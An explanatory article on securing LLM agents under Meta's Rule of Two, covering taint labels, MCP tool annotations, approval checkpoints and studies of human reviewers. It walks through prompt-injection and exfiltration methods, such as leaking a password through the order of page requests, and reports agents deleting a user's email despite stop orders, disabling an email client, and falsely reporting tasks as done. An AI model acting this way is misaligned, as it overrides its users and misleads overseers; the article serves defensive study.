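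The labels therefore have to stay attached to the content. When a session saves something, the software can attach the session's current flags, and opening the item later sets the same flags in the new session. The same applies to sub-agents. If a sub-agent reads web pages and sends a summary to a parent that can access payroll, the summary sets the parent's untrusted flag just as the pages would have. The parent's flags must also go to the sub-agent, because the parent's instructions may contain private data or an attacker's wording.

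*Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity* (2026) similarly requires software to mark sensitive data when the agent reads it and to keep the marks across sessions. Sharma and Shah want every summary to record which inputs it came from, which would let software work out the summary's label from those inputs.

Labelling everything a session writes is crude, but finer labelling is difficult. *Ghost in the Agent* (Cai and Wen, 2026) points out that searching for exact copies of hostile text misses a good deal, because a model can reword the text or let it influence a decision without repeating it. The paper's system, NeuroTaint, reconstructs these influences from the record of a run, including those that pass through memory. It does this offline, so it can reveal a leak but can't hold the call that causes it. Session-wide flags avoid the problem by treating everything the agent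 writes after reading untrusted text as affected. However, the labels build up. An assistant that reads mail every day may soon have a memory file that sets both flags as soon as a session opens it.

### What can cross without a label

Some results can safely cross from an untrusted session to a more powerful one. Suppose a sub-agent reads a stranger's email and may return only "invoice", "complaint" or "other", and ordinary code rejects any other answer. A malicious email might make the sub-agent choose the wrong word, but it can't add an instruction to the answer. The parent session can leave its untrusted flag clear if its response to each word would be acceptable even if an attacker chose it. Filing the email in a folder would usually be acceptable, but paying an invoice automatically would not.

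A free-text field doesn't qualify, even one meant for a customer's name, because an attacker can write an instruction in it. A number can't contain an instruction, but an attacker may still control its value.

*LACUNA* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) builds such limits into a programming language. A program gives the model a task and declares the type of result it expects. The model responds with code, and if that code can't produce the declared type, the compiler rejects it before any of it runs. A type with only three possible values would provide the protection described above, but a type that accepts any text would not. The compiler can also restrict which tools and data the code may use. On a benchmark of 392 tasks in four domains, agents built this way solved 76.0%, about the same as the baseline agent, so strict types need not make an agent much less useful.

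Short answers are less safe when the risk is that secrets leave the session. A yes-or-no answer about private data reveals at most one bit, but 128 such answers are enough to reveal a 128-bit encryption key. Software that releases such answers has to limit how many it gives.

### Who labels the tools?

Every check described so far depends on correct labels. Developers can label tools they write themselves, but many agents use tools written by others, which they reach through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting agents to data and services. Meta suggests that supported tool calls could include a Rule of Two configuration, so that the developer's policy determines whether an action succeeds, fails or requires approval, but its post doesn't specify a format.

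MCP already has four optional tool labels, which the Model Context Protocol's maintainers (2026) reviewed in March. They indicate whether a tool only reads, whether its changes are destructive, whether repeating a call is harmless, and whether the tool deals with an open world of outside parties. These labels fit the Rule of Two poorly. The read-only label covers the state-changing part of property C, while the open-world label combines the other part, external communication, with property A. No label covers sensitive data, which is property B.

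In the maintainers' example policy, software blocks open-world tools once a session has accessed private data. This amounts to using the sensitive flag alone. It would have stopped Email-Bot from sending Dana the price list in call 2, but the software would also need some other way of knowing that the price list was private.

Many servers provide no labels. A client should then assume that the tool can write, may be destructive and is open to the outside world, though clients vary in how strictly they do this. A two-flag check should also assume that the tool has property B. A single call to an unlabelled tool would then set both flags, and the software would hold every later call with property C.

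A server's operator can also deliberately mislabel a tool, for example as read-only when it deletes files. Under the Model Context Protocol (2025) specification, clients should therefore not trust a tool's description of itself unless it comes from a trusted server. The maintainers advise developers who need a guarantee to use network controls or a sandbox. Meta's proposal is also vulnerable to false labels. The check could use labels from a company's own servers, but for a third-party tool the developer has to write the labels or assume the tool has all three properties.

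No single tool can declare a configuration for the whole session, because the risk depends on which other tools the agent has. A tool that searches mail adds little risk if the agent can't send anything, but a lot if it can. Each tool could declare its own properties, but the client would have to combine them.

Five proposals for additional labels were open in March 2026. GitHub and OpenAI wrote one of them, on trust and sensitivity, after running into gaps when they used the Model Context Protocol (MCP) in production. According to a summary in the discussion of *SEP-1862*, a related proposal, the GitHub and OpenAI proposal would label results as well as tools and keep sensitivity markers across sessions. Labels on results would be more precise because the same mail search may return the owner's note one day and spam the next. The proposal was still a draft in March, and MCP's interest group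 on tool labels can recommend changes but not adopt them.

Even with better labels, the Model Context Protocol (MCP) won't store the flags. Its 28 July release (Model Context Protocol, 2026) made the protocol's core stateless, and PPC Land's *MCP forces ad tech to rebuild agent servers as sessions disappear* (2026) reports that the release removed the session mechanism in use since November 2024. The agent's own software, or a gateway like Muruaga's, has to store the flags and clear them only when the agent starts with a fresh context window.

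## What can still go wrong when the rule is kept?

The first version of Meta's diagram labelled the overlap between any two properties "Safe" and the centre, where all three meet, "Danger". Meta soon changed "Safe" to "Lower risk" after readers objected. An agent with any two of the properties can still be attacked, and some failures don't involve an attacker.

### The dispute over "safe"

Willison at first praised the diagram but then objected to calling the [AC] pair safe, because an agent can do harm by changing state even without access to private data. He also saw no neat fix, because an exception for one pair would make the Rule of Two less simple.

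A Hacker News commenter called ArcHound wrote that any claim that something is "safe" should be a red flag to security workers, and suggested labelling the pairs "danger" and the centre "OMG stop" instead. Another commenter, causal, preferred to keep the lethal trifecta's original three elements.

Ayzenberg called the concern about the label "100% valid", but he defended the [AC] pair itself with his broad reading of property B, under which an [AC] agent must not have access to any system that matters to its user's security. The rule's wording supports this reading, since it has always mentioned "sensitive systems" as well as private data.

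His reply covers damage to the user's own systems but not harm to other people. Meta's research assistant, an [AC] agent, may fill in forms and send requests to any address on the web. Willison gave the example of an agent that reads "don't forget to contact your senator" on a web page, gets confused and emails a senator. A malicious page could get the agent to post hundreds of false reviews of a restaurant. Neither the senator's inbox nor the review site affects the user's security, so the agent can still reach both even on the broad reading of B.

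Much of the difficulty under the broad reading is also in deciding what counts as "sensitive". If a system is sensitive whenever an attacker could do serious harm by changing it, then by definition an [AC] agent can't do serious harm. But the developer still has to predict which changes would be serious, and if they underestimate the harm, the agent will run without a checkpoint it needs. Developers can predict this more reliably by listing everything the agent can write to and asking what would happen if an attacker chose the contents of each item.

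An attacker can run up computing costs even in a sandbox that holds nothing valuable. *When Agents Do Not Stop* (2026) examines agents that endlessly repeat tool calls, retries or calls to sub-agents. The attacker can't change the agent's code and supplies only ordinary input, such as a document or a support ticket, that influences the model's output or causes an error the agent keeps trying to fix. The loop continues if the developer didn't limit repetitions and running time, or applied the limits to only part of the loop. *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) reports uncontrolled resource use and denial of service when twenty researchers spent two weeks trying to break agents on isolated virtual machines. Those agents also had email accounts and long-term memory, so they weren't [AC] agents, but wasting computing time doesn't require access to private data.

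### When a trusted source is compromised

The [BC] Email-Bot's sender check fails if an attacker has taken over a friend's account. Rebholz (2025) points out in *AI Systems Have Porous Boundaries* that attackers regularly take over accounts and write to the owners' contacts. His company sells security monitoring for agents, but the attack he describes is familiar.

Wrongly trusting an input does more damage in [BC] than in the other configurations, because the only remaining protection is the model's own resistance to injection.

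Developers may also trust installed skills too readily, because a skill looks like part of the software even though a stranger may have written it. *Can Agents Trust Their Skills?* (2026) traced attacker-controlled content from skills to the operations it influenced, and counted a vulnerability only when the content reached a sensitive operation and caused observable harm. Of the 104 verified vulnerabilities, 49 let the attacker run commands, 27 disclosed files, 22 modified files, five triggered network requests and one injected code.

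The main tests ran the agents in permissive settings with nobody present to answer prompts, which favoured the attacks. Eight of the agents had approval layers that could be configured to cover 89 of the vulnerabilities, but 31 of those (about 35%) remained exploitable. In some cases, the agent could carry out the operation without going through the approval policy, and in others the policy didn't include the operation.

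By Meta's definition, a skill written by an outsider is untrustworthy input, so an agent that loads one has property A. A developer who treats the skill as trusted has broken the rule without noticing. A friend's compromised account is harder to classify, because the developer may have reasonably decided to trust the friend before an attacker took over the account.

A [BC] agent can also do damage when none of its inputs are malicious. If Meta's High-Velocity Internal Coder writes a faulty command, the filter on its inputs won't catch it. The Decoder's *A rogue AI agent caused a serious security incident at Meta* mentions that agent-driven code changes contributed to a 13-hour outage of an Amazon Web Services tool in December 2025. Tests, staged releases and a quick way to undo changes would address this kind of failure more directly than the Rule of Two.

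### Misleading answers

An [AB] agent can't act externally on its own, but its user can act on the answer it gives. Suppose a forged invoice reaches Email-Bot, and the owner reads in the summary that a regular supplier has changed banks and wants payment by noon. If the owner pays from his own banking app, the attacker gets the money without Email-Bot making an outgoing call.

Willison acknowledged on Hacker News that this remains "a very real problem" for systems without external communication or harmful tools. In an earlier post, he quotes OpenAI's chief information security officer, Dane Stuckey, describing a mild version in which an attacker tries to bias an agent's opinion while it shops.

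How much harm misinformation in the agent's response does depends on how the reader uses it. In its list of limitations, Meta calls such misinformation a "lower consequence" outcome. That is fair for a headphone recommendation, but an owner who pays a forged invoice may lose more than he would from a leaked email.

Authors have already tried to influence automated judgements in this way. Willison recalled that the newspaper Nikkei found hidden prompts in research papers from 14 academic institutions in eight countries, telling AI tools to give favourable reviews. When he ran some of the papers through leading models of the time, the models detected the prompts and didn't follow them. His test was informal and used prompts that nobody had adapted to those models, so it is weak evidence of how models would handle an attacker who keeps revising the text.

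*Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity* proposes a standard under which an agent's decision should stay the same when an attacker adds an irrelevant passage to a document. A passage is irrelevant to the task if a correct reasoner would reach the same answer with or without it. For example, praise that a paper's authors insert about their own work is irrelevant because it doesn't change the technical contribution.

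Software that enforces the Rule of Two can't apply this standard. It can check the agent's tool calls and their arguments, but judging whether the added passage wrongly changed a decision requires knowing the right decision. An application can at least show the user which statements came from an outsider's message. The user can then see that the new bank details are only the sender's claim, and telephone the supplier before paying.

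### Narrow channels that still leak

Developers often make an [AB] agent by restricting its communication rather than removing it. Meta's travel assistant may request only web addresses that trusted sources have returned, but a hijacked model can still choose among those addresses, and an attacker can learn something from which ones it requests.

Suppose an attacker publishes 32 pages on his own site and a trusted search engine returns all of them. He assigns each letter of the alphabet to a page and injects text instructing the model to request the pages in the order that spells out a password. He can then read the password from his server log. Each request can reveal up to log₂ 32 = 5 bits, and *n* requests among *N* addresses reveal at most *n* × log₂ *N* bits. OpenAI's test of whether an address was already public would probably not stop this, because all 32 addresses are public.

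The attack is slower and easier to notice than sending out a whole mailbox at once. A limit on requests per session further reduces how much can leak, though leaking a 16-letter password takes only 16 requests. To close the channel entirely, the developer would have to choose the addresses before the agent sees any private data, or allow only sites whose logs an attacker can't read.

A list of trusted recipients leaves a different gap. *Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity* points out that a tool call can match the user's intention while its arguments carry data to someone who shouldn't have it, such as a teammate. If Email-Bot's owner asks it to send a colleague a project update, the bot might also include a salary figure from another message. The colleague is on the list, so the software would let the message through. A person reviewing each draft would often catch the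 salary figure, but a commenter on Hacker News noted that reviewers can't detect information encoded in a form that people don't see.

### Failures without an attacker

Meta says that satisfying the rule isn't sufficient protection against other risks, including agent mistakes, hallucinations, excessive privileges, the spread of spam and "attacker uplift", where the agent helps a malicious user do harm. It also says that a permitted design may still fail, for instance if a user blindly confirms a warning. Meta recommends several layers of defence and says the rule should supplement least privilege, not replace it.

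Least privilege still matters because the Rule of Two limits which kinds of access an agent can combine, but not how much of each it has. An agent that can open one project folder has property B, and so does one that can open every file in the company. Both may run as [BC], but the second can do far more damage if the model hallucinates a file path or misunderstands a request. Developers can limit that damage by removing access the task doesn't need.

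Meta itself had a broadly similar incident in March 2026. According to The Information, which saw an internal incident report, a Meta software engineer used an in-house agent to analyze a technical question that another employee had posted on an internal forum. The agent posted its answer on the forum without the engineer's approval. The Decoder adds that a second employee followed the advice, and that for nearly two hours afterwards, employees without authorization could reach systems containing sensitive company and user data. Meta classed the incident as Sev 1, its second-highest severity level. A spokesperson confirmed the incident to The Information and said "no user data was mishandled".

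The Decoder's account mentions no attacker and no injected text. The question came from a colleague, so it was trusted input by the test of authorship. An agent that works with internal material and can post on an internal forum fits the [BC] configuration. If that classification is right, the agent could have run without supervision under the Rule of Two. A hold on posting would have let the engineer read the answer first, though he might have missed the bad advice. The harm also depended on a second person, who acted on the agent's post even though it was labeled as AI-generated.

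The Decoder also cites a February 2026 report by Summer Yue, whom it describes as head of safety at Meta's AI division. She said that an agent running on OpenClaw, an open-source framework for personal assistants, had deleted her emails despite clear instructions not to and had ignored her commands to stop. An agent that reads incoming mail and can delete messages normally has all three properties, so the Rule of Two would have required supervision. Software that held each deletion until she approved it would not have depended on the model obeying her, as her typed instructions did.

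Shapira and colleagues documented further failures of judgement in agents that also ran on OpenClaw, using Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 or the open model Kimi K2.5. The researchers gave the agents unrestricted access to a command line and, in some cases, administrator rights. One agent was asked to keep information confidential but had no tool for deleting email, so it disabled its email client entirely, without properly checking that the sensitive information was gone. In several other cases, agents reported finishing a task when the state of the system showed they had not. A supervisor who relies on the agent's report would therefore miss some failures.

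Shapira and colleagues attribute part of the problem to agents that can carry out sub-tasks but don't reliably recognize when a task exceeds their competence and they should hand it back. Their eleven case studies show that such failures occur but don't measure how often, and many of the failures arose because participants were deliberately provoking the agents. In 2026, agents under test at OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta also reached outside systems without a prompt injection. The trade publication Capacity describes them as pursuing narrow objectives, such as solving a benchmark.

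### Does the rule give false comfort?

Hacker News commenter imtringued dismissed the idea as nonsense, arguing that Meta had taken the standard flow of computation, "read, process, write", and declared a program safe if it lacks one of the three. The commenter wanted developers to separate the system prompt mechanically from untrustworthy data, as they separate commands from data in database queries. Willison answered that such separation was difficult but not impossible, and pointed to Google DeepMind's CaMeL system.

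The comparison with "read, process, write" is inexact. Processing isn't one of Meta's properties, and a [BC] coding agent routinely does all three. The rule restricts whose text an agent may read and what its calls may affect. But the criticism partly holds for the broad reading of B. If "sensitive" means any system that matters, the rule amounts to little more than the principle that outsiders' text shouldn't lead to important actions without a check, which security engineers knew long before language models. Meta's contribution is to turn that principle into three questions that a developer can answer about a particular agent.

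ArcHound made the more practical complaint that a short rule leaves out the business and technical details that determine whether a risk is acceptable. In ArcHound's experience, one sentence that appeals to a company's leadership can derail a whole approach to security, especially if it offers a way to save money. Security staff would then have to argue against a rule that managers had read in a "research paper". ArcHound also feared that developers would discard established practices, many of which apply directly to agents.

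Ayzenberg replied that the rule is only a minimum bar and conceded that the word "safe" hadn't made this clear. ArcHound welcomed Willison's correction. But the old label was already circulating. A summary dated 4 November 2025 on Conffab, a site for conference material, describes Meta's diagram with "Safe" in the overlaps.

That copy lends some support to ArcHound's fear, but it doesn't show that any manager cut a security budget because of it, and ArcHound offered experience rather than data. Ayzenberg's reply describes Meta's claims fairly, since the post includes the limitations, but it gives less assurance that readers remember them. If the rule is mainly valuable for explaining the risk, as Willison thinks, its success depends on whether people who have seen only the diagram understand that an agent with only two of the properties can still be dangerous.

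A developer can reduce the danger of false comfort by reporting the agent's configuration together with the risk that remains. For example, the developer could write, "The coding agent is [BC], so anyone who takes over a trusted engineer's account may be able to control it, and nobody checks its changes to production." A manager can base a decision on that, but would learn very little from "The coding agent complies with the Rule of Two."

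## When does a task need a human checkpoint, and what should the person decide?

Under the Rule of Two, a checkpoint is mandatory only when a task needs all three properties in one session and no redesign removes any of them. Meta's post contains the pieces of a test for this but doesn't put them in order. A developer could work through them like this:

1. Does the task need all three properties? List what the agent has to read, reach and change, and disconnect any tool the list doesn't call for. If that leaves two properties or fewer, the agent can run without a checkpoint.
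2. Can the agent do the work in separate sessions or in another order? Separate sessions help if none of them has all three properties and no outsider's wording passes into a session with more access. A different order helps if the agent can finish sending before it has both read outsiders' text and opened private data.
3. Can software narrow one property far enough? It can admit text only from known senders (A), run the agent in a sandbox without private data or logins (B), or restrict messages to approved recipients (C).

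If the task still needs all three properties, the software must pause the agent until a person decides.

### A weekly digest and a stranger's question

Suppose a sales manager wants her team to get an email every Friday with industry news and the company's sales figures. The news comes from public websites, the figures come from an internal database, and sending the email changes other people's inboxes. The task needs all three properties, but it doesn't need them all in the same session.

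A task that combines news from websites with sales figures from a database doesn't need a human checkpoint if it is split between two sessions. One session reads the websites and summarizes the news. The other starts with a fresh context, opens the database and writes a paragraph about sales. Ordinary code then pastes both texts into a plain-text message and sends it to a fixed list of team members. The session that can see the sales figures never reads the news summary, so a hostile website can't influence it. The session that reads the websites can't reach the database, and neither session chooses the recipients. A website could still plant a false story in the summary.

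Suppose a shop's assistant gets an email from an unknown address. The sender says she bought a dishwasher last year and asks for a copy of her invoice. Anyone could have written the message, the invoice is in the customer records, and the reply would go outside the company.

This task needs a human checkpoint because the alternatives are inadequate. Splitting it doesn't help much. One session could read the email and pass on only an order number, but the sender chose that number, and it may belong to another customer. Reordering the steps fails because the agent has to read the question before answering it. The stranger isn't on any list of known senders or approved recipients, and a sandbox without customer records doesn't contain the invoice.

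If the software sends invoices only to the address already stored with the order, an impostor gets nothing. But this rule fails an honest customer who has changed her address, because her email may look exactly like an impostor's. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian's theorem applies here, and the agent can't tell the two apart however carefully it reads the message. An employee can check by calling the number on file, and part of the reason for involving a person is that people can find out things the agent can't.

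Meta concedes that the rule fits some sought-after uses badly, such as background processes, where asking a person is disruptive or ineffective. If nobody answers, the safe default is to leave the tool call on hold, because automatically approving it after a timeout would remove the checkpoint.

### Just before the agent acts

The checkpoint belongs immediately before the call that has property C, after the model has written the arguments but before the software runs it. At that point, the shop's employee can see the reply's recipient, text and attachment. If the shop asked her before the agent opened the email, she wouldn't know what it contained or what the agent would do about it, and once the reply had gone, it would be too late to stop another customer's invoice from being sent. Reading the email and finding the invoice do no harm outside the session, so the agent can do both unattended,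 and the employee gets one question instead of three.

Whether the software asks for approval should depend on what the session has already read as well as on the tool call itself, but many products consider only the call. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) describes how GitHub's Copilot Chat in the Visual Studio Code editor runs read-only tools without asking but asks the user before any other tool call. According to Engadget's *Claude can help manage your email inbox*, Anthropic's Claude asks by default before it sends anything from a connected Gmail account, though the user can turn this off.

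An agent that asks before every action prompts its owner even when it has read only the owner's typed request. Those extra prompts still give the owner a chance to catch the agent's own mistakes. Kolluri and colleagues acknowledge that fixed checks on trust and secrecy can replace human approval as a defence against attacks, but not against hallucinations or misread instructions.

Asking only before irreversible actions produces fewer prompts, but whether someone can undo an action has little to do with who caused it. This trigger would interrupt an owner who had just asked to erase old backups. It might let a hijacked agent change the delivery address on an order because the address can be changed back, even though the parcel may have shipped by then. It could also miss leaks, since loading a web page looks harmless but nobody can take back a password sent in the page's URL.

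Developers can combine triggers. In *Approve What, Exactly?*, Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill (2026) built a gateway that can ask for approval when a recipient is new, a payment exceeds a threshold or an action is destructive. By default, it also asks when, within ten minutes, a user's agents take more than five actions (excluding read-only ones) or spend more than $200. Such triggers would be a sensible addition for a [BC] agent, which the Rule of Two lets run unsupervised even though it can make serious mistakes.

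### Approving an action, endorsing a text or approving a plan

The software can ask the person at a checkpoint for three kinds of decision, not all of them about an action. Each kind lets the agent do different things afterwards.

| Decision | What the person judges | What then runs without another question |
|---|---|---|
| Approval of an action | Whether this call, with these arguments, should happen | That call |
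| Endorsement of data | Whether the agent may trust this text | Every later call, until other untrusted text enters the session |
| Approval of a plan | Whether these steps suit the task | The listed steps, if software holds the agent to them |

Kolluri and colleagues explain endorsement with a to-do list. A user receives a harmless email listing ten tasks, each requiring a consequential tool call, and asks the agent to do them all. The software labels the email untrusted because it came from outside, and hides its text from the model that plans the agent's actions. The agent can't continue without reading that text.

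If the agent reads the email without asking, the rest of the session counts as untrusted, and the user has to approve ten calls one by one. Alternatively, the agent can ask the user to endorse the email before it reads the text. If the user agrees, the software relabels the text as trusted, so the untrusted flag stays clear and the ten calls run without further questions.

Endorsing an email that contains ten tasks replaces ten approvals with one, but that one decision is harder. A user who approves "send the signed contract to this address" only needs to know whether that should happen. Before endorsing the whole email, the user has to judge whether any sentence in it might make the agent do something they don't want, and a planted eleventh task could look as ordinary as the other ten. The user also has to see everything the model will receive, which may be more than a mail program displays.

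A wrong endorsement also does more harm than a wrong approval, because it releases every call the text leads to, including calls the user never imagined while reading it, rather than a single call. And if the agent misunderstands a harmless task, nobody checks the resulting action before it runs. Still, one careful reading may protect the user better than ten hurried approvals, especially when the text is short and the user knows who sent it.

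With endorsement, the user answers one question instead of approving each consequential call that follows the reading, so endorsement adds an unnecessary question when no such call follows. In one of Kolluri and colleagues' test runs, a user asked for a summary of the day's appointments and a link for resetting a password. The agent only had to report what it found, so it read the calendar entries and the email without endorsement, and the user had no questions to answer.

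A person could make a similar one-time decision for private data by declaring that a document may leave the company, after which the agent could send it anywhere. Security researchers call this declassification. Kolluri and colleagues deliberately left it out and have a person approve individual calls that send data out, because whether private information may be released depends heavily on the situation. For example, the payroll office may see a salary figure that a supplier should not.

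A person approves a plan before the agent has read anything from outside. This protects against injection only if software then refuses every step that isn't in the plan, as in the fixed-plan designs that Nasr and colleagues excluded from their attacks. The person can check which tools the agent will use, but not the arguments that depend on what it finds. For the to-do list, the plan could be little more than "do what the email lists". For the dishwasher invoice, it would be "find the order, send the invoice to the sender", which looks reasonable but would still give an impostor someone else's invoice. Endorsing the impostor's email would be no better, because it may contain only a false claim and no hidden instruction. The employee needs to approve the reply itself.

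The software could still ask the user a single question about the to-do list without expecting them to look for injections. The agent would read the email and propose all ten calls, and the software would show them together for the user to judge. If the user approves, the software would run exactly those ten. This works only when the agent can write every call's arguments in advance, which it can't do if the fourth task depends on the result of the third.

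Standing rules go further than a plan because they settle decisions for future tasks. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested them with 113 people who had no professional software background. Participants supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had requested. One group first set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action, such as spending money or deleting something. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so they still had to make most decisions during the day.

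The rules reduced the average number of prompts from 18.0 to 10.9, but the group that set them blocked 20.1 percentage points less of the unrequested activity than a group that approved each action separately. The designs differed in several respects, so the rules may not be the cause. The agent also overstepped without any prompt injection, so the study didn't test injected agents. It does show that people who can decide in advance often put the decision off.

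Kodathala and colleagues offer a narrower form of advance permission. A user who approves a call can tick "allow similar", and later calls that match it need no approval. Amounts may vary up to a cap and free text up to a length limit, but recipients, accounts, file paths and web addresses must stay the same. The permission covers one tool in one session and expires. In their simulations, however, an approver who often clicked without reading did worse when this option was available, because one careless click also covered the later calls.

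### The agent that was told to confirm first

In February 2026, an agent deleted Summer Yue's email, which shows why the software itself has to prompt the person for approval. Yue described the incident in posts on X, which Willison (2026) reproduced on 23 February.

Yue had asked her OpenClaw agent to look through her inbox and suggest what to archive or delete, but told it "don't action until I tell you to". The same workflow had worked well for weeks on a small test inbox. Her real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, in which an agent's software replaces older parts of the context with a shorter summary to make room. By Yue's account, her instruction was lost in the process. The agent then started removing messages in bulk.

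Her screenshots show her asking at 6:00 pm what the agent was doing. Over the next three minutes she told it to stop three times, the last time in capitals, but it kept issuing commands. She couldn't stop it from her phone, so she ran to the computer it was running on. Hindustan Times' *Meta AI safety researcher recalls moment OpenClaw agent deleted her emails* reports that she had to kill all the processes there. Ahmed (2026), in *The world’s largest tech gathering is talking about ‘accountability laundering’*, reports that she called it a "rookie mistake".

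The request to confirm and the orders to stop were only text in the context window. The successful weeks on the test inbox showed that the model usually complied, but no checkpoint outside the model would have blocked a deletion it proposed. Yan cites the case for the same reason and adds that human intervention may come too late once an agent has started acting.

Afterwards the agent told Yue that it remembered her rule and had broken it. Her explanation could still be right, because she had just repeated the rule in her question, and a model can produce a fluent confession from whatever text is in its context. The agent also reported that it had saved the rule in its memory file. A saved rule may survive compaction better than a chat message, but the model may still not follow it.

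A hold in the software would have stopped the deletions only if it covered terminal commands, which Yue's agent used to remove the mail. A checkpoint attached only to a tool named "delete email" would have missed them. For this reason, Sharma and Shah insist that every tool call must be forced through the check by operating-system and network controls, "not by convention". A trigger limited to irreversible actions might also have failed, because by the agent's own account it had trashed and archived hundreds of messages, which a user can normally recover.

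Asking Yue to approve each deletion separately would have given her hundreds of prompts. A better checkpoint would have shown her the complete list of messages to be deleted and let the agent delete only those.

### What a payment code is tied to

An approval enforced by software can still be meaningless if the agent controls the answer, or if the person approves one action and the software runs another. Kodathala and colleagues cite several cases in which people have subverted the approval steps of agent systems.

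They base their remedy on the way banks confirm online payments. A bank may ask for a password and a code from the customer's phone. The code adds protection because a thief who has the password doesn't have the phone. But if the customer types both into the same fraudulent page, the thief gets both and the code adds no protection. An agent that asks for "yes" in its own chat window has a similar weakness, because a hijacked agent can write to the channel that carries both the question and the answer.

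European payment rules require dynamic linking, which means the bank must tie the authentication code to the amount and the payee. The customer must see both while confirming, and changing either makes the code invalid. A code for paying €40 to a bookshop can't authorize €4,000 to someone else. Kodathala and colleagues want the same for agents, so that an approval covers one exact action rather than a tool, a session or a general intention.

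Their gateway runs on a separate machine and does this in stages:

1. The agent submits a tool call. The gateway stores it in a standard form and computes a digest, a short fingerprint that changes if any part of the call changes.
2. The gateway's own code builds a card from the stored call, listing every recipient and argument, and shows it on the user's phone. The agent can add an explanation, which the card marks as untrusted.
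3. If the user approves, the phone signs the digest with a key that the agent can't reach.
4. The gateway runs the stored call once. If the agent comes back with different arguments, the gateway refuses, and a repeat of the same call needs a new approval.

To test the card, the researchers replayed 609 pairs of a user task and an injected action from AgentDojo, with the agent falsely describing what it was doing. The approver was a program that compared what it saw with the user's task. When it saw only the agent's description, the injected action went through 54% of the time. With the card, this fell to 3%, all from actions that the gateway's policy allowed without asking. For another simulated approver, which accepted the agent's explanation whenever one appeared, the rate was still 54% with the card. It fell to 5% when the researchers removed the explanation. Developers should probably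 leave the agent's explanation off the prompt, or at least keep it closed until the user asks for it.

These approvers were programs, and the one that made comparisons was more careful than any person would be, so the figures are weak evidence of how often people would notice. They do isolate the effect of the display.

The comparison with payments is limited because amount and payee describe most of what matters about a bank transfer, while the harm in an email may be in its body or an attachment. In one set of simulations, 20% of the injected actions got through when the card showed only payee and amount, compared with 6% with the full card. An agent's approval prompt therefore has to show more than a bank's does, so the user has more to read.

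In every AgentDojo test, a card that trusted code displayed on the agent's own computer did as well as one shown on the phone. Kodathala and colleagues report this as a negative result and point out that their experiments never let the attacker take over the computer's display, which is the attack a second device is meant to guard against.

Common developer tools don't yet provide all of this. Researchers audited ten toolkits and similar systems for running agents, and in eight approval mechanisms they could measure whether the call that ran was the one the person had approved. Three mechanisms guaranteed this, one did so partly, and four did not. A developer who adds a pause with one of those four nominally meets the Rule of Two's demand for supervision, but the action that runs may not be the one the person approved.

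## How reliably do people catch an unsafe action?

A checkpoint fails if the person approves a harmful action, even when the software holds the agent's call, displays it accurately and runs exactly what the person approved. Two experiments from August 2026 measured how often people block unsafe actions. In one, people blocked about one in seven dangerous commands. In the other, people who decided on each action separately blocked about 60% of the actions that went beyond the user's request.

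### One dangerous command among routine prompts

The lower figure comes from Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), an announcement about the company's coding agent. Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor to code in an environment built for the study, not on their own projects. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not which behaviour was being studied. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the displayed text changed, so nothing dangerous ran.

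The testers blocked the command in 143 cases, or 13.6%. Auto mode's classifier, a model that reviews each call in place of the user, blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. The classifier blocked 800 commands that a tester had approved and allowed six that a tester had blocked.

The testers would also have added little as a second check. The classifier missed 116 commands, and the testers caught about 5% of those. Requiring approval from both would have raised the share blocked only from 89.0% to 89.6%.

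Testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. Approval fatigue would produce this pattern, but some of the drop could have another cause. People who click quickly see more prompts, so the testers who got past 50 may have been less careful from the start.

Anthropic tested its own product and published the result while making that product the default. Its classifier targets irreversible, destructive or outward-facing actions, and a clearly dangerous command is probably one of these. Anthropic also doesn't report how often the testers or the classifier blocked harmless commands in this experiment, and a reviewer who rejected everything would have scored 100%.

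The testers worked in a disposable environment with nothing of their own to lose, so someone who noticed a destructive command might have approved it anyway to get on with the session. The experiment measured what people allowed, which may understate what they noticed. A developer guarding a live database would probably look harder. But the testers knew they were under evaluation, which may have made them more careful than usual, and a real attacker would try to make the command look routine. The 13.6% is therefore a rough guide to other settings, but even a large improvement would leave most dangerous commands approved.

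### What a 97% approval rate reveals

Anthropic also reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts. It takes this as a sign that many users click without reading, but acknowledges that most prompts are probably for safe, routine commands.

The approval rate is weak evidence of whether people catch dangerous calls. If one prompt in a thousand were dangerous, a perfect reviewer who rejected only that one would approve 99.9% of prompts, and a reviewer who never looked would approve 100%. Real users reject 3%, presumably including many harmless calls they didn't want. To measure how many dangerous calls people catch, researchers have to plant some, as Anthropic did.

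Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code shows them before it starts work. Plans appear less often than permission prompts and are written in ordinary language, and users often have opinions about how the work should be done. But users may reject a plan because they prefer another approach, so the rejection rate doesn't measure how reliably they catch attacks.

### Eighteen actions, seven of them unrequested

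In the study of standing rules, Yan reported both kinds of error: unrequested actions that people allowed and necessary actions that they blocked. Yan preregistered the study, fixing the main outcomes and analyses before collecting the data. The 113 participants all lived in the United States, and each received $10 for a session of about 11 minutes.

The simulated day covered morning email, a trip to the airport and evening follow-up. Eleven of the 18 actions were necessary, such as booking a $35 ride. The other seven were unrequested and included reading the user's bank transactions, permanently deleting an old timesheet and buying a $25 lounge pass. Every prompt described the action in plain language, with the amount, recipient or data involved.

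Yan tested standing rules, separate approval of every action, and a third design in which a model let some actions through and referred the rest to the participant.

| Design | People | Unrequested actions blocked | Prompts per person | Average time per person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approve each action | 34 | 60% | 18.0 | 142 seconds |
| Model triage | 44 | 54% | 10.0 | 120 seconds |
| Standing rules | 35 | 40% | 10.9 | 129 seconds, including writing the rules |

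Necessary actions went ahead 94% of the time with individual approval and 97% with triage, and the rate was also high with standing rules. So participants weren't blocking unsafe actions just by refusing everything.

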